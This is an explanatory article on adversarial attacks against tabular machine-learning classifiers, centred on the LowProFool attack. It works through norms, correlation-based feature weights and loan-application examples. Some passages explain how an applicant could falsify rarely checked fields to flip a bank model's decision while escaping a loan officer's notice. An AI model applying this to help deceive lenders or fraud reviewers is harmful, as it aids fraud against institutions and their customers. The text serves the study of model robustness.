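# Adapting image adversarial attacks to tabular data by changing low-importance features, and why the results may not be feasible

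## Adversarial attacks on images, and what changes with tables

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Most early research dealt with images, where a change too faint to see can make a model mistake a whale for a turtle. But many of the models that banks, hospitals and security teams rely on use tables, where each row is a record, such as a loan application, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) adapted the image methods to such records in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. Their attack, LowProFool, penalises changes to the columns that matter most for the decision, so it favours changes to columns that a human checker would probably skip.

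Other studies followed. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that introduce or apply attacks on tabular models. Two doubts about the approach recur: whether a person would fail to notice the changes, and whether the altered record could exist. Both arise from differences between pixels and table columns.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

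A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, and for a loan application, they are the entries in the table's columns. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual neural-network classifier, which computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier returns the class with the largest number.

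The loss measures how bad the model's answer is, given the correct label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has one number per feature, the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The attack changes the input in the direction of the gradient, which raises the loss and so lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

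### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a classifier give a wrong answer. If x is the original input and r is the perturbation, the vector of changes, then the altered input is x + r. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) posed the search for an adversarial example as the optimisation problem of finding the shortest r for which the classifier assigns x + r to a target class, while every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The last condition ensures that the result is still a valid image, and it is easy to overlook because it is so easy to satisfy for images.

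A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. If there are only two classes, such as loan granted and loan refused, the two are equivalent because only one wrong class is possible.

"Shortest" needs a measure of length, and the literature uses four, all called norms. For r = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) they give:

- ℓ0, the number of features that change: 2.
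- ℓ1, the sum of the changes without their signs: 0.7.
- ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of squares: 0.5.
- ℓ∞, the largest single change: 0.4.

An attacker can change every feature a little under an ℓ∞ limit, or a few features by any amount under an ℓ0 limit.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. If each of n features moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the coefficients. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is still ε, however many features there are. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score shifts by about 3.1 for a 32 × 32 colour thumbnail, which has 3,072 values,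 and by 0.02 for a record with 20 columns. The comparison is crude, since a model with few columns tends to put more weight on each of them, but it is a reason to expect that an attack on a table must move individual values further than an attack on an image does.

### Four attacks built for pictures

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also due to Goodfellow and colleagues, applies this idea to a neural network in a single step. It changes the input x to x + ε·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so every feature moves up or down by exactly ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a step of ε = 0.25 made a simple classifier misclassify 99.9% of the altered digits. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. FGSM is designed for speed and does not look for the smallest change.

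Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attacker starts at a random point within an allowed region around x, takes a step along the sign of the gradient, projects the result back into the region if it has left it, and repeats. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each feature to within ε of its original value. The team ran the attack from 100,000 starting points for each of five images, and the final losses were close together. They took this as evidence that an attack using only gradients would seldom do much better. PGD leaves the choice of allowed region open, and theirs was meant to represent visual similarity.

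*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest change in ℓ2 norm that crosses the classifier's decision boundary. For a linear two-class model that classifies by the sign of the score w·x + b, this change is perpendicular to the boundary and equals r = −(score/‖w‖²)·w. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20 and r is (−2.4, −3.2), a move of length 4 that lands exactly on the boundary. For a neural network, the algorithm replaces the model with its linear approximation at the current point, makes this move, and repeats until the label changes, with a final overshoot of 2%. It is not guaranteed to find the true minimum, but its perturbations were on average about a fifth the size of those from FGSM. The feature with the larger coefficient moves further, which will matter for the loan applicant.

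Carlini and Wagner's attack combines both aims by minimising the norm of r plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty is the gap between the highest logit among the other classes and the logit of the target class, and it drops to zero once the target class has the highest logit. A binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as a function of an unrestricted variable, and the function only returns values in that range. Counting only valid images as successes, the attack succeeded on every image in their tests, even against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

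All four need the gradient, so they assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs for the inputs they submit. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two ways to attack without the gradient. The attacker can send many queries and adjust the input according to the outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the result also fools the real one. Attacks that use a substitute tend to be weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images. Its robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) was 46% in the white-box case and more than 64% against weaker black-box and substitute-based attacks. A real loan applicant would have black-box access at best, and Ballet and colleagues concede that white-box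 attacks often do not match real ones.

### Why a small norm serves pictures fairly well

Every pixel holds the same kind of quantity on the same scale, so it makes sense to add up changes across pixels or to put one limit on all of them. In a table, one column may be in euros and the next in years. Even in images, though, equal changes may not be equally perceptible. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, cite earlier work that counted a change as more perceptible where the surrounding pixels vary little.

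Image files also provide a natural unit for measuring small changes. A typical file stores each brightness value as one of 256 levels, and Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to a change smaller than one level, because the file format discards such differences anyway. This gives a reason for the ℓ∞ limit that does not depend on human eyesight.

Keeping the image valid also takes little work. If an attack pushes a brightness above 255 or below 0, the attacker clips it to the nearest end of the range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes in its account of FGSM. Brightness levels must also be whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round at the end. Rounding sometimes made an attack fail, so they then changed pixels one level at a time until it worked again, and this repair always succeeded. After clipping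 and rounding, no further validity check is needed, because any grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255 is an image.

Most people can also judge by eye whether an altered picture still shows what the original showed, because they can tell a cat from a dog without training.

Researchers used that last advantage to learn the limits of norms. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people online to say what small pictures showed. One group saw originals, another saw adversarial examples made to fool only the model, and a third saw pictures about as far from the originals but designed to mislead people too. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

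| Norm and distance | Originals | Made to fool the model | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

So a small norm does not guarantee that two pictures look alike. The distance can also be large when they do look alike, since a slight rotation or shift can alter more than 3,000 of a thumbnail's 3,072 values while hardly bothering a viewer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a similar example of a digit that is closer to some digits of other classes than to a noisy copy of itself, whether measured by ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2. Sharif and colleagues, who worked with thumbnails and particular thresholds, found that the usual limits permit visible changes. They do not claim that earlier attacks made such changes.

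### Columns in place of pixels

A loan application might have columns for age, yearly income, employment status, mortgage debt, card debt, total debt and number of pets. On the raw numbers, a norm treats one year of age and one euro of income as equal changes. The usual remedy, rescaling each column to run from 0 to 1, only partly helps. If ages in the data span 80 years and incomes span 200,000 euros, a change of 0.05 is four years of age or 10,000 euros of income. In a yes-or-no column, the same change produces a value that is neither yes nor no. The mismatch is worst with FGSM because, as Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing*, it assumes the same attack strength in every dimension.

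Numerical distance does not measure differences in meaning either. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". The ℓ0 norm of that change is 1, the smallest possible, yet the applicant is now a different kind of borrower, and a refusal may be the right answer. Ballet and colleagues had argued that the flaws of norms apply less to tables, since nobody can manipulate a record the way one manipulates an image. This is fair for rotations, because a tilted photograph can look the same while being far from the original in norm, and records have no equivalent. But the argument does not address cases like the applicant's, where a change with a small norm makes a large difference in meaning.

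Columns also depend on one another more strictly than pixels do. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. An attack that slightly changes all three separately will usually break this equality, and clipping each value to its own range will not restore it. This is one of several kinds of constraints, the rules that real records obey.

Two sources seem to disagree about how easily people can spot adversarial changes in tables, but I think they answer different questions. Ballet and colleagues say that tables are harder to judge than images because reading them takes expert knowledge. He and colleagues say that changes in tables are easier to notice. They compare an FGSM attack on a photograph of a koala, where the change is invisible, with the same attack on a diabetes record, where the altered values are plain to read. Anyone can spot a changed number with the original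 record alongside, but a loan officer sees only the one application and must decide whether it is credible. That decision depends on which entries the officer checks closely.

Ballet and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who has been turned down by a bank's model and is willing to enter false information to get the loan. He could inflate his salary. An attack such as DeepFool would tend to do this, because the smallest change that reverses the model's decision falls mostly on the features to which the model responds most strongly. But salary is also the entry a loan officer is most likely to verify, so the applicant leaves it alone and changes the number of pets.

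The drawing for the example shows both routes crossing the same boundary, one along the salary axis and the other along the pets axis. The authors expect the pets route to be longer in the ordinary norm but less perceptible. They measure perceptibility with a weighted norm, which gives more weight to changes in columns that an expert would check. The attack works only if the model uses the number of pets and the loan officer doesn't care about it, since otherwise lying about pets would either fail to win the loan or be no safer than lying about salary.

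Ballet and colleagues also require the altered entries to make sense in context, with bounds and rounding where necessary. Altered pixels meet this requirement almost automatically, but altering a table can produce impossible entries, such as 3.7 pets on an application.

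## Measuring how noticeable a change is by weighting features

The weighted norm behind LowProFool depends on an argument about how people check records. Ballet and colleagues assume that an expert concentrates on a few columns, and that these are the ones the expert considers important for the decision. They conclude that changes to the other columns are less likely to be noticed.

Experts probably read selectively, since verifying an entry takes time and may require a document from the applicant. But they may not select the columns that matter most for the decision. A loan officer might instead check whatever is quickest to verify, or whatever the bank's rules prescribe.

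The conclusion also overlooks that entries can contradict each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an income that does not fit the applicant's employment status or declared expenses. A false entry in a column that nobody checks can likewise arouse suspicion if it conflicts with one that somebody does check. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, raise this objection to Ballet and colleagues' approach and add that anomaly-detection software can also find such inconsistencies. They also consider it subjective and impractical to have an expert judge every altered record. Ballet and colleagues avoid that labour by computing the weights from the data, but no expert has confirmed those weights. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that nobody had tested this measure or its rivals against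 human judgement.

### The weighted norm

Each feature j receives a positive number v_j, its feature weight, which stands for how likely an expert is to investigate it. The noticeability of a perturbation r is then

d_v(r) = ‖v ⊙ r‖

where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. With the ℓ2 norm, this is the square root of (v₁r₁)² + (v₂r₂)² + … over all the features. Ballet and colleagues' definition squares the norm, but this does not affect which of two perturbations comes out as more noticeable.

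Suppose that a loan application has three columns, salary, card debt and number of pets, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Salaries span 200,000 euros and pets run from 0 to 10. The weights are 0.89 for salary, 0.44 for card debt and 0.11 for pets. An applicant with one pet could obtain the loan through either of two lies:

| Lie | r (salary, card debt, pets) | Ordinary ℓ2 norm | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
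| 20,000 euros more salary | (0.10, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.089 |
| Four more pets | (0, 0, 0.40) | 0.40 | 0.044 |

The lie about pets is four times as large as the lie about salary in the ordinary norm, but only half as large in the weighted one. Since the weights for salary and pets differ by a factor of eight, it would take eight extra pets to match 20,000 euros of extra salary. But an officer who usually ignores the pets column might well notice an application with nine pets. The weighted norm cannot reflect this because it grows in proportion to the size of the change, regardless of how unusual the resulting value is.

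The weighted norm only ranks perturbations against each other. Ballet and colleagues introduce perceptibility as a value between 0 and 1, but a norm has no upper limit, and a weighted norm of 0.044 does not mean a 4.4% chance that someone will notice the change.

### Weights from correlation

To obtain the weights, Ballet and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between each feature and the label. This is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it lies between −1 and 1. Its square is the share of the label's variance that a straight-line relation with the feature explains, as Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) set out in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. If the label has only two values, coded 0 and 1, the correlation can also be written as

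ρ = √(p(1 − p)) · (m₁ − m₀) / s

where p is the share of records with label 1, m₁ and m₀ are the feature's averages among records with label 1 and label 0, and s is its standard deviation over all records. If half of past borrowers repaid, those who repaid earned 16,000 euros more on average, and the standard deviation of salaries is 20,000 euros, then ρ = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The weight uses the absolute value, so a debt that goes with default counts as much as a salary that goes equally strongly with repayment.

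The weights in the example come from correlations of 0.40 for salary, −0.20 for card debt and 0.05 for pets. Ballet and colleagues write that they divide the vector of correlations by its ℓ2 norm to get a vector of length 1. The norm here is 0.45, so the weights are 0.89, 0.44 and 0.11. Their printed formula, however, divides by the square of the norm, 0.2025, which gives 1.98, 0.99 and 0.25. This discrepancy makes every weighted norm in the example 2.22 times as large, but the lie about salary is still twice as noticeable as the lie about pets. It would affect comparisons between datasets, because the factor depends on each dataset's correlations.

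Correlation, when used as a weight, does not depend on a column's units, but the perturbation r does, so the columns still need rescaling for the weights to be meaningful. He et al., who list seven properties of an imperceptible change, use a separate measure that divides each change by the column's standard deviation.

Small correlations are also unreliable. In a table of 400 records, a column unrelated to repayment will typically show a correlation of around 0.05 by chance, as large as the one for pets. The eightfold allowance for pets could therefore be mostly noise. If a correlation were exactly zero, any change to that column would count as unnoticeable, which is why Ballet and colleagues require every weight to be positive. Columns with unordered categories, such as employment status, have no natural Pearson correlation, and the team dropped them from its experiments.

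### Four meanings of importance

For their argument, Ballet and colleagues need weights that describe how much attention an expert pays to each feature, but their formula measures each feature's correlation with the label. Researchers also use "importance" to mean a feature's influence on the model or the effort needed to change it. These four quantities may agree for salary on a loan application, but they often differ.

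A feature's correlation with the label is a property of the data, while its influence is a property of the trained model. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) gives an example in which the two differ. The label is true if A0 and A1 are both true, or if B0 and B1 are both true. A fifth feature matches the label 75% of the time. If the first four features are independent coin flips, each has a correlation of about 0.38 with the label, while the fifth has about 0.50. Correlation weights would therefore protect the fifth feature most, even though a model that has learned the rule ignores it, because the first four determine the label completely. In the paper's experiment, a program that builds decision trees had an error of 18.8% with all the features, and 0% after a search had removed the unhelpful ones.

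A feature's influence can be defined in more than one way. It is often measured with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging how much the model's output changes as each feature becomes known. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of these values. The interventional version was better at showing applicants how to change a model's prediction. The observational version, which accounts for relations between features, recovered more of the true causes in biological data when the model used only a few features.

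LowProFool exploits the difference between how much a feature influences the model and how much attention it gets. Suppose a linear model classifies by the sign of a score in which feature j has the coefficient w_j. The perturbation with the smallest weighted ℓ2 norm that reaches the boundary changes each feature in proportion to w_j / v_j², where v_j is the feature's weight. In the earlier DeepFool example, with coefficients 3 and 4, the smallest change in the ordinary norm was (−2.4, −3.2). If the second feature has twice the weight of the first, the best change becomes about (−4.6, −1.5). Its ordinary length rises from 4 to 4.9, but most of the change is now in the feature with the lower weight. The attacker gains most from a feature with a large coefficient and a small weight. If the weights equalled the absolute coefficients, no feature would offer this advantage, and each would contribute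 equally to the change in score under the best attack.

A bank could try to bring this about with software that shows an expert which entries to verify for a particular applicant. *Detecting Potential Local Adversarial Examples for Human-Interpretable Defense* (Renard, Laugel and colleagues, 2018), which shares authors with LowProFool, proposed such software. It looks for nearby points where the model's decision flips, trains a simple decision tree around them, and lists the features on which the tree relies most. In the paper's one illustration, an applicant obtains credit by giving his age as 46 instead of 47. The amount of credit and the credit history rank above age, but Renard and colleagues would have the expert check age first because it is the highest-ranked feature that a client could easily falsify. With such software, the loan officer in the earlier example would learn that the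 number of pets had swung the decision, so lying about it would no longer be safe. This was work in progress, and they had not yet tested it against established attacks.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) measure attention more directly. They study fraud detection, and their weights reflect how likely human investigators are to inspect each field. LowProFool computes its weights from only the data and the labels, so they would be the same for any model trained on the table, but the paper describes them as each feature's contribution to the model.

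How noticeable a change is also differs from how much effort it takes. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tabular data. They give the example of a fraudster whose transaction record includes the amount and the type of phone. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is noticeable, but it certainly costs something. They therefore propose limiting what the attacker spends. The cost can also depend on the direction of the change, so that raising a value costs more than lowering it, whereas a weighted norm treats both alike.

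Effort depends partly on attention, because an entry that somebody verifies takes more work to fake. An applicant can easily write down a false salary, but forging a payslip to support it is harder. To account for this, Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's expected gain by the expected loss from detection, which measures both considerations in the same unit.

The confusion matters in practice because the same correlations can lead to opposite weights. In *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) train models to withstand attacks and want the training examples to resemble real ones. They reason that more important features should be allowed larger changes, so one of their methods weights each feature by the inverse of its absolute correlation. The loan applicant's lie about pets would then have a weighted norm 32 times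 that of the lie about salary, rather than half of it, as with Ballet and colleagues' weights. Neither calculation is wrong, because Ballet and colleagues' weights concern what an expert might overlook, while the inverse weights concern where an attack is likely to have most effect.

### Where correlation misleads

Correlation can fail badly even as a measure of how much a feature matters for the label. Suppose a shop's records have one yes-or-no column for whether the buyer's card is foreign and another for whether the delivery address is foreign. The four combinations are equally common, and an order is fraudulent exactly when the two answers differ (an exclusive or). Half of the orders with foreign cards are fraudulent, and so are half of those with domestic cards, so this column has zero correlation with fraud. The same is true of the address column. Both columns therefore get zero weight,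 even though together they determine whether an order is fraudulent and a fraud investigator would compare them first.

Guyon and Elisseeff use exclusive or to show that two variables can be useless separately but useful together. John and colleagues use the same function in an example with five yes-or-no features, of which one is indispensable, two can replace each other, and two are irrelevant. All five have zero correlation with the label, so correlation weights cannot distinguish the indispensable feature from the irrelevant ones.

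A single column's correlation with the label can also mislead if the relation is U-shaped. Suppose a hospital's patients have temperatures of 35, 37 or 39 degrees in equal numbers, and those at 35 and 39 deteriorate while those at 37 do not. The average temperature is 37 in both groups, so the correlation is zero, although a nurse would look at the temperature straight away. Guyon and Elisseeff explain that correlation detects only linear relations, and suggest transforming the variable first, for instance by squaring it. Squaring the raw temperatures only raises the correlation to about 0.02. Squaring the distance from 37 degrees raises it to 1, but this requires knowing that 37 is the healthy value.

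Near-duplicate columns cause a different kind of error. Suppose an application asks for both yearly salary and taxable income, which are almost the same for most people, and the two columns have equal weights. If an applicant inflates only the salary, the weighted norm is the weight times the change. If he inflates both by the same amount, the norm is 1.41 times as large. Changing only the salary therefore counts as less noticeable under the weighted norm, although an officer is more likely to notice an application in which the two figures disagree.

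Weighting features by a measure of influence instead of correlation also has problems. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) considers a linear model with two correlated features, one of which has no effect on the output. Conditional Shapley values can still assign credit to that feature. Marginal Shapley values avoid this, but computing them involves evaluating the model on combinations of values far from the training data, such as a high salary with a low taxable income.

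A correlation may hold in only part of the data. Itzhakev and colleagues describe a loan dataset in which a high credit score goes strongly with approval, while approval for applicants with low scores depends on other factors, such as income or debt. Suppose that 80% of applicants have high scores and all of them get loans, while the other 20% get loans only if their income is above the median. If income and score are unrelated, the correlation with approval is 0.67 for the score and 0.33 for income, so income gets half as much weight as the score. But every refused applicant has a low score, and income alone decides the outcome for applicants with low scores. The weight for income is therefore too low for refused applicants, whose applications need checking because they have a reason to cheat.

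Ballet and colleagues chose Pearson correlation because it is simple and because a linear relation across the whole dataset might resemble an expert's intuition. They note that the expert's knowledge could be modelled in other ways, which is a reasonable reply to some of the hard cases. The weighted norm accepts any positive weights, so an attacker could transform the temperature before computing its correlation, compute separate weights for applicants with low scores, or ask loan officers what they check.

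No choice of weights solves the problem of near-duplicates, because representing that two columns may change together but not separately takes a matrix, not one number per column. Erdemir and colleagues use the general form ‖Ωr‖, where Ω is a matrix. The weighted norm is the special case in which Ω is diagonal. Another case is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. If salary and taxable income have a correlation of 0.95, raising one of them by a standard deviation gives a distance of 3.2, while raising both gives 1.01, so the inconsistent application now correctly has the larger value. The shop's two columns remain a problem. They are uncorrelated across all orders, so the Mahalanobis distance treats them as unrelated, even though the investigator's only test is whether they match.

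## LowProFool, the attack that penalises changes to important features

Because the weighted norm can only compare proposed changes, Ballet and colleagues designed LowProFool to search for a false record that gets the desired label and whose changes have a small weighted norm. They replace the problem they would ideally solve with one that gradient descent can handle.

### The ideal problem and its substitute

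Let f be the classifier, x the original record and t the target class, such as "loan granted". The ideal attack finds the perturbation r that solves

minimise d_v(r), subject to f(x + r) = t and x + r ∈ A

where d_v(r) is the weighted norm and A is the set of valid records. Without the first condition the best answer would be to change nothing. Without the second, the applicant could declare 3.7 pets or a negative debt.

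Szegedy and colleagues posed a problem of the same form for images, but their valid set only limited the range of each pixel. For loan applications, the valid set A would also have to exclude any application whose total debt differs from the sum of its individual debts, and it would need many other rules. The definition does not list these rules, so whoever runs the attack has to supply them.

Gradient descent cannot use either condition directly. A classifier's answer is "granted" or "refused", and a tiny change to one entry almost never switches it, so the gradient of the answer is zero nearly everywhere and gives no hint about which entry to change. Membership of A is a yes-or-no matter too. LowProFool therefore minimises

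loss(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

If the first term is the cross-entropy for the target class, it is 1.31 when the model gives an applicant a 27% chance of a loan. It falls to 0.69 at 50%, where a two-class model's prediction changes. Small changes to the entries affect the probability even when the predicted class stays the same, so the loss has a useful gradient.

The second term is the weighted norm multiplied by a positive number λ, which sets how much the norm counts relative to the loss. With λ = 1, a change that adds one to the weighted norm reduces the total only if it lowers the loss by more than one. The formula does not include the valid set A, which LowProFool handles separately by restricting each feature to a range.

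### The algorithm, line by line

1. Set r to zero, so that the search starts from the original record.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to r, and move r a small step in the opposite direction.
3. Add r to x, and clip each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Of all the altered records along the way that the model puts in class t, return the one with the smallest weighted norm.

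In step 2, the loss pushes each feature towards the target class in proportion to the feature's influence on the model at that point. The penalty pulls the feature back towards its original value with a strength of λv_j²r_j / ‖v ⊙ r‖. This strength grows with the square of the feature weight, so if one feature has nine times the weight of another, the penalty pulls it back 81 times as strongly for the same change.

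At the start, this expression is zero divided by zero, so a program has to either treat it as zero or begin from a tiny non-zero perturbation. If the program treats it as zero, the first step depends only on the loss, as in an unweighted attack. The weights affect the direction from the second step onwards.

Step 5 is necessary because the search does not stop when the label changes. The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so the search may continue well past the decision boundary, and an earlier record may be less noticeable than the last one. If no record reaches class t during the search, the attack fails.

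IBM's software library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, includes a version of LowProFool that takes 100 steps by default. The step size starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 2% with each step. Users can replace the Pearson correlations with their own feature weights and require a higher probability for the target class than the default of 0.5. When the attack fails on a record, the library returns the original record. Averaging the size of the changes over all returned records therefore counts each failure as a change of zero, which makes an attack that often fails seem to make smaller changes than it does when it succeeds.

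*Constrained Adaptive Attack* used very different settings, following its policy of reusing the values proposed in each attack's paper. It ran LowProFool for 20,000 steps of size 0.001 with λ = 8.5, and the other gradient attacks in its comparison for 10 steps.

### The exact answer for a linear model

For a linear model without range limits, a short formula gives the best possible perturbation, and no search is necessary. Suppose the model grants the loan when the score w·x + b is positive, and the applicant's current score is m, a negative number. He needs changes that raise the score by −m, so the sum of w_jr_j over all features must equal −m. (Strictly, he needs a hair more, since the formula lands on the boundary.)

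Now measure each change in weighted units, z_j = v_jr_j. The weighted norm of r is the ordinary norm of z, and one weighted unit of feature j raises the score by w_j / v_j. This turns the task into the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already solved for DeepFool, with w_j / v_j in place of w_j. Their solution gives z, and dividing each z_j by v_j gives

r_j = −m · (w_j / v_j²) / Σ_k (w_k² / v_k²)

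One factor of 1/v_j arises because a lower weight increases the feature's effect on the classifier's output per weighted unit of change. The other arises because each weighted unit is a larger change in the feature itself when the weight is low. If all the weights are equal, they cancel and the formula gives the same perturbation as DeepFool.

For example, a model might have only two features, income and number of pets, with coefficients w = (1, 0.2), feature weights v = (0.9, 0.1) and a score of m = −1. Income has five times as much influence on the model as pets, but nine times the feature weight. Without feature weights, the best change is (0.96, 0.19), which is almost entirely a change to income. With them, w_j / v_j² is 1.23 for income and 20 for pets, the sum in the denominator is 5.23, and the best change is (0.24, 3.82). The change to pets now accounts for 76% of the rise in the score,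 compared with 4% without feature weights.

But 3.82 is an impossible value if the column runs from 0 to 1. If the applicant has no pets, his entry starts at 0 and clipping limits it to 1. That change adds only 0.2 to the score, so the other 0.8 must come from changing income.

| Attack | r (income, pets) | Ordinary ℓ2 norm | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | (0.96, 0.19) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
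| With weights | (0.24, 3.82) | 3.83 | 0.44 |
| With weights, pets limited to 1 | (0.80, 1.00) | 1.28 | 0.73 |

Weighting halves the weighted norm when there is no range limit, but reduces it by only about 16% when there is one. Under the limit, the applicant still has to misstate his income by most of the amount he wanted to avoid, and he also has to claim the highest number of pets in the data. LowProFool favours changes to features with little influence and even less weight. These changes have to be large, so they will often reach the ends of the features' ranges.

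The example also shows why LowProFool clips during the search. Clipping only the final answer, (0.24, 3.82), would give (0.24, 1), which has a score of −0.56, so the loan would still be refused. With clipping at every step, the search can change income instead once the pets feature reaches its limit.

The toolbox accepts norms other than ℓ2, and the choice affects how much the applicant misreports each feature. With a weighted ℓ1 norm and no range limits, the solution with the smallest norm changes only the feature with the largest ratio of coefficient to weight. This ratio is 2 for pets and 1.1 for income, so the applicant would add 5 units of pets and leave his income unchanged. Under a weighted ℓ∞ norm, both features change, income by 0.36 and pets by 3.21. Once the limit on pets applies, ℓ1 and ℓ2 lead to the same answer, because income is the only other feature he can change.

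### How λ decides whether the attack works

The formula gives the best perturbation, but LowProFool minimises a compromise between noticeability and loss, and where it ends up depends on λ. For the linear model, this can be worked out exactly. Suppose the model turns a score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−s) of granting the loan. The loss then pushes feature j with a force of (1 − p)w_j. The search settles where this equals the pull of the penalty:

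(1 − p)w_j = λv_j²r_j / ‖v ⊙ r‖

Dividing both sides by v_j, squaring and adding up over the features gives (1 − p)²S² = λ², where S² = Σ_k (w_k² / v_k²), the denominator from before. So the search settles at p = 1 − λ/S. In the example, S is 2.29. Without range limits, different values of λ lead to these results:

| λ | Final probability of a loan | r (income, pets) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
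| 0.5 | 0.78 | (0.54, 8.69) | Granted, with more change than needed |
| 1.0 | 0.56 | (0.30, 4.79) | Granted |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | (0.08, 1.36) | Refused |
| 1.7 | 0.27 | (0, 0) | Refused, with nothing changed |

The final record gets the loan only if λ is below S/2, or 1.14. Just under that value, the search settles close to the best perturbation. With a much smaller λ, the search goes too far, and step 5 has to pick a better record from earlier on the path. That record may not be close to the best one, because step 5 can only choose among records the path visits. As λ approaches zero, the path becomes that of an unweighted attack, which crosses the boundary at (0.96, 0.19).

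The search changes nothing when λ is above 1.67, because the penalty uses the norm rather than its square. The norm pulls r towards zero with the same overall strength however small r is, so the pull of the loss must exceed a threshold before r moves from zero. The squared norm, which Ballet and colleagues use in their definition of d_v, would have no such threshold, because its pull shrinks to zero as r does.

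Range limits lower the largest λ that works. With pets limited to 1, the final record gets the loan only if λ is below about 0.56, so λ = 1 no longer works. How far a feature can change depends on its starting value, which varies between applicants, so a single λ for a whole dataset can suit one applicant and be too strict for another. With a neural network, the suitable λ varies further because a feature's influence also differs from record to record.

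The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the weights. If every weight halves, λ must double to have the same effect. Ballet and colleagues describe weights whose ℓ2 norm is 1, while the toolbox by default makes them sum to 1. For the loan application with correlations of 0.40, −0.20 and 0.05, the salary weight is 0.89 under the first convention and 0.62 under the second. The toolbox's default λ of 1.5 is therefore equivalent to about 1.04 with Ballet and colleagues' weights. The value of 8.5 in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* would keep the search from moving at all in the two-feature example, though it could suit a model with much larger coefficients.

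Even with a good λ, the search can run out of steps. The loss moves pets slowly because their coefficient is small. Its gradient with respect to pets is at most 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.15, so twenty thousand steps of size 0.001 can raise pets by no more than 2.9, which is short of the best value of 3.82. The toolbox's 100 shrinking steps can raise them by no more than 1.3. In both cases, the attack would have to make up the difference with income or fail. Gradient descent is slow to change the features that the weights penalise least, which may be one reason why LowProFool is set to run for so many steps.

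### Its relation to earlier attacks

*TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, describes LowProFool as an updated version of DeepFool. The description fits their aims, since both look for the smallest change that switches the label, though they measure its size differently. Their methods are less alike. DeepFool repeatedly jumps to an approximate boundary, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out amounts to gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself. Unlike LowProFool, DeepFool has no λ to choose and stops as soon as it crosses the boundary.

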